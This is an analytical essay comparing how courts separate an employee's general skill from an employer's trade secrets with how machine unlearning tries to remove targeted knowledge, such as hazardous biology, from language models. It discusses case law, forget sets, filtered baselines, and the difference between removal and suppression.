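# Separating General Competence from Specific Knowledge: Trade Secret Law and Machine Unlearning

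## Why compare a departing employee with a language model?

Trade secret law lets a business stop others from taking or exploiting its confidential commercial information. Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for making a trained AI model lose a chosen part of what it learned. American courts have worked on trade secret law since the middle of the nineteenth century, while most of the research on unlearning is about ten years old. Both are difficult because a person or system has learned a small amount of objectionable knowledge together with a large body of unobjectionable knowledge.

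An employee who changes firms is the familiar case. Tempo Instrument, an American maker of time delay relays, hired Herbert Fischer for his experience with transistor circuits at other manufacturers, according to Quimbee's *Tempo Instrument v. Logitek*, a short brief of the case. At Tempo he learned how the company bought parts for its circuits, built them and tested them. He also learned its "Gate circuit", which he understood to be a secret. Tempo later sued both Fischer and a competitor, Logitek. By then he had the skill he had brought to the job, the working methods he had learned there, and knowledge of a circuit design that Tempo regarded as its own. All of this was knowledge about transistor circuits, and what he learned later presumably built on what he already knew.

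Now take a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can explain how cells divide and how vaccines work, because its developer trained it on an enormous quantity of text that covers such things. The same text may have included something worse. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of a scientific paper on designing novel flu viruses. The developer would like to keep the general biology and lose the hazardous biology, and the second is largely built out of the first. (To say that a model "knows" something is shorthand: it can produce correct text on the subject.)

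### What a trade secret is

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. That is roughly the definition in the two texts that now govern most American cases, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted in some version. In *Tempo Instrument, Inc. v. Logitek, Inc.* (1964), Tempo had trouble showing both secrecy and value. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York accepted that the company had made some showing of secrecy for the Gate circuit, but saw little evidence of it for the purchasing, manufacturing and testing techniques. The court also doubted that the techniques were worth much. If they were, Tempo should have had an edge over the 115 other firms in the business, but Fischer swore that, as far as he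 knew, some company besides Logitek had underbid Tempo every time.

The Restatement (First) of Torts, a 1939 summary of the case law, defined a trade secret a little differently, as a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a firm uses in its business. Murphy, in *Can't Get It Out of My Head*, a law review article on remembered information, notes that the modern statutes dropped the requirement of use. The change allows for secrets about what does not work. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), a law firm's commentary on such "negative know-how", imagines Joseph Swan, Thomas Edison's rival in the race for the light bulb, learning the details of Edison's ten thousand failures and so being able to skip them all. Such knowledge is specific and valuable, but it is very hard to tell from ordinary experience.

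A trade secret gives its owner weaker rights than a patent, because a competitor who discovers the same process honestly may use it. Liability requires misappropriation, which under the federal statute involves wrongs such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty to keep the secret.

An employee may take general skill and knowledge to any later job, no matter who paid for the learning. The Boston Bar Association's *Distinguishing Employees' General Skill or Knowledge from Protectable Trade Secrets* explains that under the Massachusetts version of this rule, which goes back to at least 1912, an employer cannot claim an employee's general skill as a secret even when the employee acquired it on the job. The rule's stated purpose is to serve the public interest by letting workers change jobs and practise their profession, and by making firms compete. Courts have several tests for telling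 general skill from trade secrets, and the tests do not always give the same result.

### Why courts leave memory alone

The employee remembers an item whichever side it falls on. The best-known statement of this comes from a 1911 New York appeal, *Peerless Pattern Co. v. Pictorial Review Co.* A former Peerless employee had joined Pictorial Review and was soliciting Peerless's customers from memory. OpenJurist, a case law archive, lists the decision as Pictorial Review's appeal against a temporary injunction, an order that restrains a party until trial. The appeal court held that using remembered information did not by itself justify stopping him. It said that equity, the branch of law that injunctions come from, had no power to make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory".

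The sentence from *Peerless* is still quoted. Willamette Law Online's *Peterson Mach. Co. v. May* (2021) opens with it, in a summary of a 2021 Oregon Court of Appeals ruling that upheld a trial court's dismissal of a machinery manufacturer's trade secret claims after an employee left for a competitor. But people tend to quote the sentence without its condition. The full version, which Murphy reproduces, permits the use of old knowledge in a new job "if it involves no breach of confidence". It was also an open question whether the customer information in *Peerless* was secret. Murphy thinks *Peerless* has not held up as a general licence to use whatever one remembers, and the later cases support him.

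A second, more vivid stock phrase is that nobody has to undergo a "prefrontal lobotomy" before leaving one company for a competitor. Steptoe's *Total Recall*, a law firm's note on remembered secrets, cites Shadur's (1985) opinion in *Fleming Sales Co., Inc. v. Bailey* for this adage. In that Illinois federal case, a sales company accused a former associate, Joseph Bailey, of misappropriating its trade secrets, among other wrongs.

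Neither remark means that memorising a secret makes it free to use. In *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868), a Massachusetts court held an employee to his promise not to disclose a secret process for making gunny cloth, even though he carried the process in his memory. A 1999 Washington case, *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker*, shows the odd results of the opposite rule. Two employees, Rieck and Kiser, had done essentially the same thing with their old firm's customer information, but the trial court excluded damages for whatever an employee had merely remembered. Rieck said he remembered his top fifty customers, and the two men ended up owing very different sums. The higher court called the result unfair and held that memorising the information made no difference.

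A court therefore controls conduct. For example, in *First Interstate BancSystem v. Hubert*, decided in Wyoming in July 2022, seven bank employees had resigned on the same day and joined a competitor. The bank complained that they had left with "deep knowledge" of its customers' accounts in their heads. The judge agreed that a person can misappropriate a secret by remembering it. But the bank lost on its trade secret claims because, as Steptoe recounts, it had no evidence that the seven had used that knowledge for themselves or their new employer. They had told customers, in general terms, that they had changed jobs.

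Restraining use is hard because people use what they know without deciding to. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, imagines an employee named Charles who spent years at one company finding out that an approach did not work. At his next company, his team asks whether to try it, and Charles shakes his head. Has he stolen a secret? Pritt also describes an Oregon federal court that would not make a former sales representative go through the "fiction" of calling buyers to ask for contact details he already had. Courts can forbid disclosure, but they are reluctant to order people to pretend not to know something.

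### How a model holds what it learned

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what text the model produces in response to a user's input. Training sets these numbers. The developer's software runs an example from the training data through the model, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output for that example closer to it. The software repeats this for every example in the dataset.

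Each training example shifts a great many weights slightly, and later examples shift many of the same weights again, so the flu paper is not stored in any particular place. The result is a set of patterns that nobody can read directly. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting it from a database, because the model has no separate piece that one could identify as the flu paper and erase.

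Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it no longer has or shows chosen knowledge, called the target knowledge, without training it again from the start. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the goal as a model that "behaves like" one trained on the same data minus the part to be unlearned. Engineers cannot point to the target knowledge inside the weights, so they use examples. The forget set represents what should go, and might contain papers on making viruses more dangerous. The retain set represents what should stay, such as ordinary biology texts and general prose. Most methods adjust the weights so that the model does badly on the forget set while holding steady on the retain set. Whether two collections of documents can really represent two bodies of knowledge is a separate and difficult question.

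Under Liu's definition, successful unlearning should yield a model close to the filtered baseline, which is a comparable model trained from scratch without the hazardous papers. A developer who could easily build that baseline would not need unlearning. But training a large model again is expensive, and finding what to leave out takes a lot of work. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. For the largest models, the baseline is therefore often missing, and people have to guess how it would behave. Liu asks what a model that had never learned that Joe Biden is a politician should say when someone asks who he is. It might admit ignorance or confidently make something up, and either answer would be consistent with never having known.

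Testers can also check unlearning through relearning, a method with no counterpart in a courtroom. After unlearning, they train the model a little more and watch how readily the target knowledge returns. Fast recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was never removed. Liu remarks that unlearning "can be unlearned" when it rests on empirical adjustments with no formal guarantee.

### Restraining use and removing knowledge

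Courts restrain the use of knowledge because they cannot take it out of anyone's head, and the cases from *Peerless* onwards treat that as a fact the law must adapt to. Unlearning, by contrast, is meant to remove the knowledge itself. If it worked fully, a developer could remove the Gate circuit from a model and leave its skill with transistors, which no court would do to Fischer. The developer would then have no need to police what happened afterwards.

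Many methods called unlearning are meant to do less than that. Cooper and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguish two aims that the technical literature conflates, removal and suppression. Removal takes the influence of information out of the model's weights. They say the dependable way to do this is to train a new model on data that leaves out the offending item, such as that single paper on flu viruses. Suppression leaves the information in the weights but keeps it from reaching the user. For example, a filter can block any generated picture that resembles Spiderman, though the model behind it can still draw him. Cooper and colleagues doubt that suppression should be called unlearning at all, and liken it to the guardrails that developers put on a model's behaviour for other reasons.

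The distinction between removal and suppression is not clear-cut, because removal in this strict sense applies to discrete pieces of data. A developer can leave a paper out of the training data, but nobody has a clear procedure for leaving out "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", which a model may assemble from patterns spread over thousands of harmless documents. Removal also does not determine what the model will produce, since a user can supply the missing information in a question. Cooper and colleagues therefore think that removal is often neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling outputs, and that suppression may sometimes be the better thing to work on.

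Suppression is a familiar remedy in employment cases. An injunction forbids an employee to use a secret but leaves it in the employee's memory, and an output filter does much the same to a model. The closest parallel is a technique Liu calls "just asking," in which the developer instructs the model to pretend that it does not know who Harry Potter is. This works best for subjects the model has learned well, because it needs that information to avoid them. It may backfire for an obscure person's home address, because the instruction has to describe what it is meant to hide. Liu asks, "Is pretending to unlearn, as humans often do, sufficient?" The Oregon court faced a version of the same question when it refused to make a salesman telephone for numbers he already had.

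An employee differs from a model in ways that limit the comparison. In *Du Pont v. Masland* (1917), a trade secret case, the Supreme Court relied on the duty of confidence the defendant had accepted, without deciding whether the secret was property. A model has accepted no such duty, and a court cannot hold it in contempt, so any duty has to fall on the people who build and use it. The law lets employees take their general skill to a new job partly because they need to earn a living. A model has no career to protect, but its users lose when unlearning removes too much, such as a medical student whose questions are close to the hazardous material.

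The reasons for removing knowledge also vary, and trade secret law fits some better than others. Liu distinguishes unlearning that gives back private or copyrighted data from unlearning that corrects a model by removing something dangerous or false. In the first case, the data has an owner with a grievance, like Tempo, and money may settle it. In Liu's illustration, if Bob has eaten Alice's cheesecake, she would rather he paid for it than returned it. Hazardous biology has no such owner, and compensation would not stop the model from helping the next person who asks it for a virus.

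The comparison is an aid to analysis and has no legal force. No court is known to have used the line between general skill and trade secrets to judge whether a model has unlearned anything. But courts have spent more than a century drawing that line for people who could not forget what they had learned, and unlearning research can measure what happens when somebody tries to make a system forget.

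## How do courts separate general skill from trade secrets?

American courts weigh a list of factors, which varies somewhat by state, rather than apply a single test. In many cases the factors conflict. Saunders and Golden (2018) studied these factors in *Skill or Secret* and observed that judges have not always drawn the line between general skill and trade secrets consistently.

The nearest thing to a national list of factors is in comment d to section 42 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995). Section 42 covers employees who breach a confidence. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose restatements summarise American case law. A restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do.

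### What the employer has to prove

Comment d follows the usual rule that employees keep their general skill even when the employer paid for the training. The American Law Institute traces the problem to England's Statute of Apprentices of 1562, which required apprentices to serve a master for seven years. The master got something back for the training, and the apprentice could eventually sell the skill to anyone. Modern employees serve no fixed term, so their employers rely on a duty of loyalty during the job, contracts that restrict later competition where the state allows them, and rights in specific secret information.

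The employer must prove that a trade secret exists and that the employer owns it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the employee is free to use the knowledge. The employer must also define the information well enough for a court to test the claim, and a court may ask for more detail when the information is closely connected to general skill.

Courts are more willing to recognise a secret in specialised information unique to the employer's business than in information known around the industry or derived from skills common in the trade. The employer's case is stronger if competitors tried to develop the same thing independently and failed, because ordinary skill in the trade was presumably not enough. If, as Fischer swore, some competitor always underbid Tempo, that would weaken Tempo's case by suggesting that its rivals could do the same work.

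The relative contribution of employer and employee "can also be relevant", though the institute does not explain how much weight this factor carries. But under another comment on the same section, the employer owns valuable information that an employee produces as part of assigned duties, even if the employee drew on personal knowledge and skill to produce it. If a firm hires a chemist to find a better glue, for example, the firm owns the recipe. An employee's contribution can therefore help to show that know-how is general skill, but it is no defence once a court has decided that the know-how is a trade secret and that developing it was the employee's job.

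A court is also more likely to find a trade secret if the employee left with written formulas, blueprints, plans or customer lists. In its comment on customer lists, the institute reasons that when an employee takes a written list, or tries to memorise one before leaving, a court may infer that the information was valuable and hard to get honestly. The copying is evidence of a trade secret, even though it does not make the information any more secret. Information the employee merely remembered is less likely to count as a trade secret, but the institute warns that this inference is not conclusive.

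Under the final rule in Comment d, courts ordinarily will not protect information that is so closely integrated with an employee's whole work experience that protecting it would keep the employee from getting a job that matches their general qualifications. The employer has to accept a competitor benefiting from such information, even if it is valuable and unknown outside the firm.

In a 2000 Massachusetts case, the product testing company Intertek sued several former salespeople over their knowledge of which customers had a "good", "bad" or "in-between" relationship with the company. According to the Boston Bar Association, Judge Gants ruled that this was general knowledge. He wrote that every salesman inevitably knows such things and cannot help using them, so if they were secret, no salesman could ever work for a competitor.

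### Four factors in Massachusetts

Massachusetts courts have applied considerations like these for decades without stating a test. The Boston Bar Association's 2018 review of the case law identifies the four that judges use most, none of which decides a case alone: the employee's experience before taking the job, their part in developing the alleged secret, whether the secret was a working product or an unfinished idea, and whether the employee took documents or only memories.

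The employee's prior experience was the main factor in the Massachusetts Appeals Court's decision in *Dynamics Research Corp. v. Analytic Sciences Corp.* (1980). Dynamics Research, a defence contractor, ran an information service called TIRAS for military customers. It collected data on how guidance instruments in missiles, submarines and aircraft broke down, and its engineers used the data to write reports and recommend repairs or new designs. In 1967 the company hired Robert Bicknell, who had two graduate degrees in engineering, had managed the Titan II missile's guidance programme in the Air Force, and had become an assistant director of a laboratory at MIT. He had helped to evaluate the company's system while at MIT, and the company hired him partly because he already understood it. At the end of 1971 he left for Analytic Sciences, telling his employer that he was going to compete. By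 May 1972, Analytic had proposed a rival service for a missile programme whose business Dynamics Research also wanted.

A master, an official whom the court appointed to hear the evidence, concluded that the "structure and function" of TIRAS was a trade secret. The trial judge sent the report back and told him to identify the secret features that set TIRAS apart from other systems. He returned with three characteristics that he considered unique, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court was not impressed by any of them:

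- The company's engineers did more than report data. They used it to anticipate problems and influence the customer's project, which the company called a "forcing function". The court reduced this to the obvious notion that whoever manages an information system should know something about the field.
- TIRAS collected a detailed life history of each instrument. The court called this "a jargonization of the obvious". The company had also described both this feature and the role of its engineers in a sales brochure, and one of its engineers had presented them in a conference paper.
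- TIRAS used "threaded lists", a way of organising computer files that was common in the industry. The particular structure of the company's files might have deserved protection, but there was no evidence that Bicknell or Analytic had used it or meant to. Analytic had contracted with General Electric for a different set of programs.

The court held that when an employee arrives with this much experience, the employer has a "heavy burden of isolating the secret". It must also show that the employee stays free to use both the skill he brought and what he learned on the job. Dynamics Research could not say how much of Bicknell's ability had come from TIRAS. The court thought the company was close to claiming that it owned his skill.

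The company also argued that nobody else offered such a service. That was true because few firms could assemble enough good engineers, and the court held that uniqueness alone does not make something a trade secret. This qualifies the Restatement's preference for information unique to the employer, since a firm may be the only one doing something because others lack the staff or have not tried.

Bicknell's nondisclosure agreement did not help the trade secret claim either, because the court held that an agreement "cannot make secret that which is not secret". Murphy cites an estimate that about 57 per cent of American workers definitely or probably work under a nondisclosure agreement.

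*Junker v. Plummer* (1946) had the opposite outcome. The employer had a novel machine for combining shoe cloth, and the employees had never seen a combining machine before working there. Several of them left for a competitor and duplicated it. The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, ruled that the machine was a trade secret. In both cases the judges compared what the employees knew when they left with what they would have known without the job. Bicknell would still have known a great deal about guidance systems and how to manage data on them, while the shoe workers would have known nothing about the machine.

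Courts favour experienced employees because society loses most when a highly trained specialist cannot practise. This is slightly perverse for the employer, because the specialist can also do the employer the most damage.

In *Chomerics, Inc. v. Ehrreich* (1981), a case about plastics that conduct electricity, the employee's part in developing the information mattered. Ehrreich had been personally involved in all of Chomerics's inventions in the field, which the court described as his "almost private domain". He had worked on a conductive gasket containing less than 10 per cent silver, then moved to a competitor that soon patented one. Chomerics lost, even though it had made him keep his laboratory notebooks locked up, a fairly clear sign that it wanted the work to stay secret. The appeals court treated phrases such as "confidential know-how" in the master's report as mere conclusions of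 law, which did not establish that the law protected the information.

An older case about cardboard toys, *New Method Die & Cut-Out Co. v. Milton Bradley Co.* (1935), had a similar outcome. The employee had known much of the manufacturing process from earlier work and had substantially helped develop the rest, and the court regarded the process as the product of his knowledge. This line of cases is hard to reconcile fully with the Restatement's rule that an employer owns what an employee produces as part of assigned duties. The decisions are easiest to defend where the employee mostly applied skill that would be just as useful elsewhere.

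Ehrreich also won because the gasket had not worked while he was at Chomerics. The court found that he left with only "possibilities and goals" that nobody had achieved. The shoe-cloth machine, by contrast, was already in "actual and substantial production" when the employees copied it. It is easier to describe a working machine and to tell whether someone has copied it.

It is less certain whether courts should still hold an unfinished project against an employer. These cases predate October 2018, when Massachusetts's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act took effect. The uniform act does not require a trade secret to be in use, and the American Law Institute also rejects that requirement, partly because it can leave a firm unprotected while its research is under way.

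Documents usually make the employer's case easier. In *Pacific Packaging Products v. Barenboim* (2010), five employees had allegedly left with sales reports, cost books, invoices and spreadsheets to set up a competing company. The judge granted a preliminary injunction and focused almost entirely on the documents, because showing that someone has competed unfairly from memory is not "an easy task". To avoid an injunction, the defendants had falsely assured the court that they had got rid of every paper and electronic copy. The court later found that they had committed fraud on the court and awarded the employer more than $1 million in fees and costs.

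But an employee can lose a trade secret case without having taken any documents. In *Jet Spray Cooler, Inc. v. Crampton* (1972), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a court can forbid the use of remembered information if the information is confidential. The state's Appeals Court later described the decision as protecting the engineering information in a consultant's report that the company had bought, but not the company's planned improvements, which a former engineer had worked on himself. The company had taken precautions to protect the report but, as far as the findings showed, little else.

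An employee who takes documents can also win a trade secret case. Bicknell left Dynamics Research with at least sixty documents, including a sales forecast that named the company's customers and prospects. The appeals court did not decide whether they were confidential, because the company had offered no evidence for calculating its losses.

### Knowledge that does not come apart

English judges have asked more directly whether a piece of knowledge can be separated from the rest of what a person knows. In *Printers and Finishers Limited v Holloway* (1965), the knowledge concerned flock printing, which fixes short fibres to a surface to give it a velvety finish. Cross J asked whether the information was a separate part of the employee's stock of knowledge, and whether a person "of ordinary honesty and intelligence" would recognise it as the former employer's property.

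For particular features of the plant, the employer's case failed both parts of the test. An employee might not realise that a feature was peculiar to that factory, and even one who did would find it hard to separate that knowledge from his general knowledge of flock printing and his skill in running the equipment. Cross J also thought that a person of average honesty would see nothing wrong in making such memories available to a new employer, and that enforcing standards ordinary people would reject would defeat the law's purpose. He made an exception for information that an employee deliberately memorises to use elsewhere, and suggested that an employer who wanted more protection should ask for it in the contract.

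Cross J's test and the American rule about close integration can give different answers. The American rule depends on whether the employee could still get a suitable job. A printer who had to avoid one feature of one plant probably could, so an American court might protect the information. Cross J would let the printer use it, because the printer could not reasonably be expected to keep it separate from everything else he knew about the work.

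The Court of Appeal made separability one factor among several in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). A sales manager had left to compete with his former employer, and his contract did not restrict his use of confidential information. According to *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, a digest of the case, the court said judges should consider the nature of the job, since someone who handles confidential material every day should know that it is sensitive. They should also consider the nature of the information, whether the employer impressed its confidentiality on the employee, and whether it "can be easily isolated" from information the employee is free to use.

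The court in *Faccenda* also distinguished between current and former employees. A current employee owes a duty of good faith, and breaks it by copying or deliberately memorising a customer list for later use. After the job ends, the implied duty covers only trade secrets and information of comparable sensitivity. Employees must therefore keep some information confidential while they hold the job but may use it after they leave, even if it has not been published.

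European Union law protects the same freedom in general terms. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 provides no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills acquired honestly in the normal course of their work. Its preamble also excludes such experience and skills from the definition of a trade secret. These provisions determine which side should win once a court has classified the knowledge, but they do not include a test for classifying it, so a judge with a hard case still needs something like Cross J's test.

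### Secret but free to use

General skill and secret information can overlap. Hrdy (2019), in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, argues that American courts have largely forgotten this. Trade secret law encourages employers to share secrets with their staff, as long as they take reasonable measures to maintain secrecy. But courts in all fifty states hold that an employer cannot protect an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. A properly shared secret can therefore lose its protection by becoming part of the employee's general skill.

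To apply the rule correctly, a court has to ask whether the information is generally known and, if it is not, whether it has nevertheless become part of the employee's general skill. Hrdy finds that many courts ask only whether people outside the company know the information, or whether the employee knew it before taking the job. These courts overlook information that is secret but that the employee is still allowed to use. As a result, an injunction can keep employees out of a new job even if they never signed a non-competition agreement.

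*Chomerics* is a good example of the category that Hrdy thinks courts overlook. The research was closely guarded, so a court that considered only secrecy could easily have ruled for the company. *Dynamics Research* is more mixed. In much of the opinion, the judges show that the features of TIRAS were obvious or published, a question on which Hrdy says courts rely too heavily. But they also say that Bicknell could use the knowledge and skill he had gained through TIRAS.

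A busy court might understandably stop at the first question, whether the information is generally known, because brochures, conference papers and competitors' products can provide evidence of that. No comparable evidence exists for whether secret information has become part of someone's skill. Some guidance comes from Hrdy's account of the rule's original purpose, in which courts once read trade secret law as excluding whatever an employee needed to keep working in the profession. The Restatement's rule about close integration serves much the same purpose, but judges have to predict what work the employee could get without the information.

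### Secrets that an employee remembers

Once a court has decided that something is a trade secret, it is usually no defence that the employee only remembered it. The Supreme Court of Washington explained why at length in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999). In that insurance case, the trial court had ordered one employee, Kiser, to pay $73,306 and another, Rieck, to pay less than $6,000 because Rieck had relied on his memory.

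The Supreme Court of Washington noted that the uniform act defines a trade secret as information and gives "method" and "technique" as examples, neither of which has to be on paper. The judges therefore rejected an older "memory rule", which allowed former agents to use customer names they remembered. They quoted a criticism from a legal treatise that such a rule rewards good memory and penalises forgetfulness. They also cited an Illinois case in which it made no difference whether someone had traced blueprints, memorised them with a photographic memory, or learned them through constant exposure at work.

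The last of these examples goes rather far, because constant exposure at work is also how people acquire general skill. The court in *Nowogroski* did not explain how to tell such skill from a trade secret, because it did not have to. By the time the case reached the state's highest court, nobody disputed that the customer information was a trade secret, and Rieck had admitted knowing that the lists were confidential. The court only had to decide whether memorising the information removed the protection. Not every state agrees even on that question, and Georgia's courts have declined to protect customer information that exists only in an employee's memory.

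Employers who sue over remembered information also have trouble proving their claims. In *First Interstate BancSystem v. Hubert* (2022), the Wyoming bank lacked evidence that anyone had used the information. According to Steptoe, the court also held that the customers' identities were not secret, because the public could find out who many of them were. The firm advises companies that hire from competitors to record how they develop their products, in case they later have to show that the work was their own.

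Murphy thinks courts should first decide whether information is a trade secret, and then consider the employee's memory when asking whether the employee did anything wrong. Courts have instead tended to ask whether remembered information is a trade secret at all. Both the uniform act and the federal statute make liability depend on what the defendant knew or had reason to know. Murphy therefore distinguishes employees who memorise information on purpose, recall it and know its source, recall it without remembering the source, or mistake it for their own idea. Drawing on cognitive science, he argues that in many of these cases the employee lacks the knowledge that liability requires. An engineer who sincerely believes she has just invented something she is in fact remembering would presumably not be liable.

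This fits the statutes better than a blanket rule for or against memory, but it would be difficult to apply. "Reason to know" covers people who should have realised where an idea came from, so sincerely forgetting the source may not always excuse them. An employer will rarely be able to show which kind of remembering occurred. Even deliberate memorisation, the easiest case in theory, may leave no more evidence than ordinary learning.

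### When a competitor hires the employee

The company that hires the employee often has more money than the employee, which makes it an attractive defendant, but it is liable only if its own conduct was wrongful too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had obtained source code and other confidential information as xAI employees left. Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without leave to amend.

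The amended complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew that Li might have revealed any. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the amended complaint did not fix the original's faults. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports Lin's view that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

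As reported, the ruling means that asking a candidate about earlier jobs is not enough by itself for a lawsuit, though it does not sort Li's knowledge into skill and secrets. Employers hire experienced people for what they have learned elsewhere, and an interviewer can hardly assess that without asking about earlier jobs. If employers could be sued just for asking, they could not safely hire from competitors, and the freedom to take general skill to a new job would be much less useful.

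### The same questions for a model

Researchers could apply most of these factors to a language model, and prior experience carries over best. To judge Bicknell, the court had to reconstruct from his career what he would have known without TIRAS. Researchers could test the equivalent directly with the filtered baseline, which never saw the target data. If the baseline can explain a piece of biology, that knowledge did not depend on the hazardous papers, so finding it in the original model is no reason to think it came from them. The same test provides some of what courts learn from competitors' failures, since a rival's failure to develop a process is evidence of what general skill can achieve unaided.

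The rule about close integration also carries over to unlearning, but the question is whether the model's users can still do legitimate work afterwards. The people who prepare the data are a looser equivalent of Cross J's honest employee. If informed people cannot agree whether a document belongs in the forget set or the retain set, the knowledge in it may not be separable in the way the method assumes.

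Three considerations in trade secret cases have no clear counterpart in machine unlearning. Courts give employees credit for helping to develop information partly because they used their own skill to do it, and a model has no such claim to its training data. A model also has no guilty or innocent state of mind for a court to examine. Finally, trade secret law protects only what an owner has tried to keep secret, whereas the hazardous knowledge a developer wants to remove may come from published papers. Public availability defeats a trade secret claim, but it does not settle whether a chatbot should explain the information to anyone who asks.

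| What a court considers | Question to ask of a model | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Has the employer isolated the secret and left the employee's skill free? | Can the developer specify the target knowledge and show that the rest of the model's ability remains? | Close |
| What did the employee know before the job? | Does the filtered baseline have the knowledge anyway? | Close |
| Is the information unique to the firm or common in the trade? | Does the knowledge come from a few documents or from a large part of the training data? | Partial |
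| Have competitors tried and failed to develop it? | Do comparable models fail to work it out without the target data? | Partial |
| Did the employee help to develop it? | None | No clear counterpart |
| Was it a working product or an unfinished idea? | Can the model give usable instructions, or only describe the aim? | Partial |
| Did the employee take documents or only memories? | Does the model reproduce the source text, or only the knowledge in it? | Partial |
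| Would protection keep the employee from suitable work? | Would removal stop users from doing legitimate work with the model? | Close, but the loss falls on users |
| Would an honest employee recognise the information as the employer's? | Can informed people agree on what belongs in the forget set? | Partial |
| Did the employer take steps to keep it secret? | None, since the target knowledge may already be public | No counterpart |
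| Did the employee memorise it on purpose, or know that it was secret? | None | No counterpart |
| Did the employee use or disclose it? | Does the model reveal the knowledge when users ask for it? | Close |

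## What exactly is to be removed?

A court cannot separate an employee's skill from an employer's secrets until the employer says what the secrets are. Lawyers call this identifying the secrets with particularity, and if a firm fails to do it, a court can overturn a verdict in the firm's favor.

That happened to Coda Development, the company of Frantisek Hrabal, a Czech inventor of self-inflating tyres. In September 2022 a federal jury in Ohio found that Goodyear had misappropriated five of Coda's secrets and awarded Coda $64 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and in December 2025 the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that specialises in patents, agreed with her. In the legal commentary *Verdict Deflated*, Crouch (2025) highlights the court's distinction between describing what something does and identifying the knowledge behind it.

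One of the five secrets was Coda's "design and development" of a part that carries air around a tyre. Coda defined this secret by ten functions of the part, such as connecting to the pump and holding the filter. In *Coda Development s.r.o. v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company*, Judge Cunningham (2025) held that this described the finished part and left out the secret, which would have been how to make it. Two more claims had much the same defect. A claim about test results failed because Coda could not show that Goodyear had used them.

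The last claimed secret was the pump's location in the sidewall, just above the rim. Coda had published that location in a 2007 patent application and a 2008 magazine article, and Hrabal agreed at trial that it was public. Coda then argued that the secret concerned the sidewall of a conventional tyre. But those words were missing from the list of secrets the trial court had ordered it to supply, and the appeals court would not let Coda add them so late.

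Applied Predictive Technologies (APT), which sells software for analysing business experiments, was vague in another way. While at the consultancy McKinsey, John Stoddard helped to evaluate APT's product and shared the company's documents with Morgan Davis, a consultant at another firm. The two later founded a competitor, MarketDial. APT claimed fourteen categories of information as trade secrets, including a deployment guide and customised data feeds. In *Applied Predictive Technologies, Inc. v. MarketDial, Inc.*, Judge Prost (2026) upheld a ruling against APT, partly because it had given only "cursory, high-level descriptions" of these categories. APT had also cited more than 200 exhibits, but the court had no duty to search them for secrets. Utah's statute, one of the two laws APT sued under, has no particularity requirement as such, but Prost held that a claimant must still define the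 secret well enough for a judge or jury to decide whether it is one.

WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports another loss from the same month, by a company that had described its appointment-booking software by what it "did, not how it did it". Without the underlying code or methods, the court could not tell the secret parts from the generally known ones.

Vague claims threaten general skill because a claim to a function covers every way of performing it, including those any competent engineer would think of. If Coda's definition had stood, an engineer who had worked on its air interface could hardly have designed another without legal risk. Employees also need to know what is being claimed before they can show that it is common knowledge, which became possible in *Dynamics Research* once the judge insisted on a list of features. And a claimant who has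 not committed to a definition can wait to see what the competitor builds, then describe that as the secret.

### A target made of examples

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something has to define it with a forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the forget set lists exactly which training data to remove. The unlearned model should then come close to the filtered baseline, so it may keep whatever it would have learned from the remaining data, even facts that also appear in the forget set.

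Requests to unlearn something dangerous seldom come with such a list. If a model is supposed to forget how to make bombs, someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. Harmless requests can be just as unclear. In another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Yoon and colleagues regard these choices as policy decisions and, like Cooper and colleagues, would not call mere suppression unlearning.

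In these cases the forget set is a sample that stands for an idea, so it is less precise than a good legal definition. A trade secret claim does not restrict the use of anything it leaves out, but a forget set has no such boundary. Unlearning the listed examples also changes how the model handles similar text, so the model can lose things that nobody listed. It can also keep a listed fact and express it in different words. What happens to anything in neither the forget set nor the retain set depends on how the method generalises. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, accordingly treats the construction of the forgetting data as critical to whether an evaluation is valid.

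The strict definition also differs from trade secret law in its treatment of general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by another company's model. If this made the developer's model better at mathematics in general, the strict definition would require unlearning to remove that improvement, because the baseline would lack it. Trade secret law would let an employee keep a similar improvement gained on the job.

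### Facts, texts and capabilities

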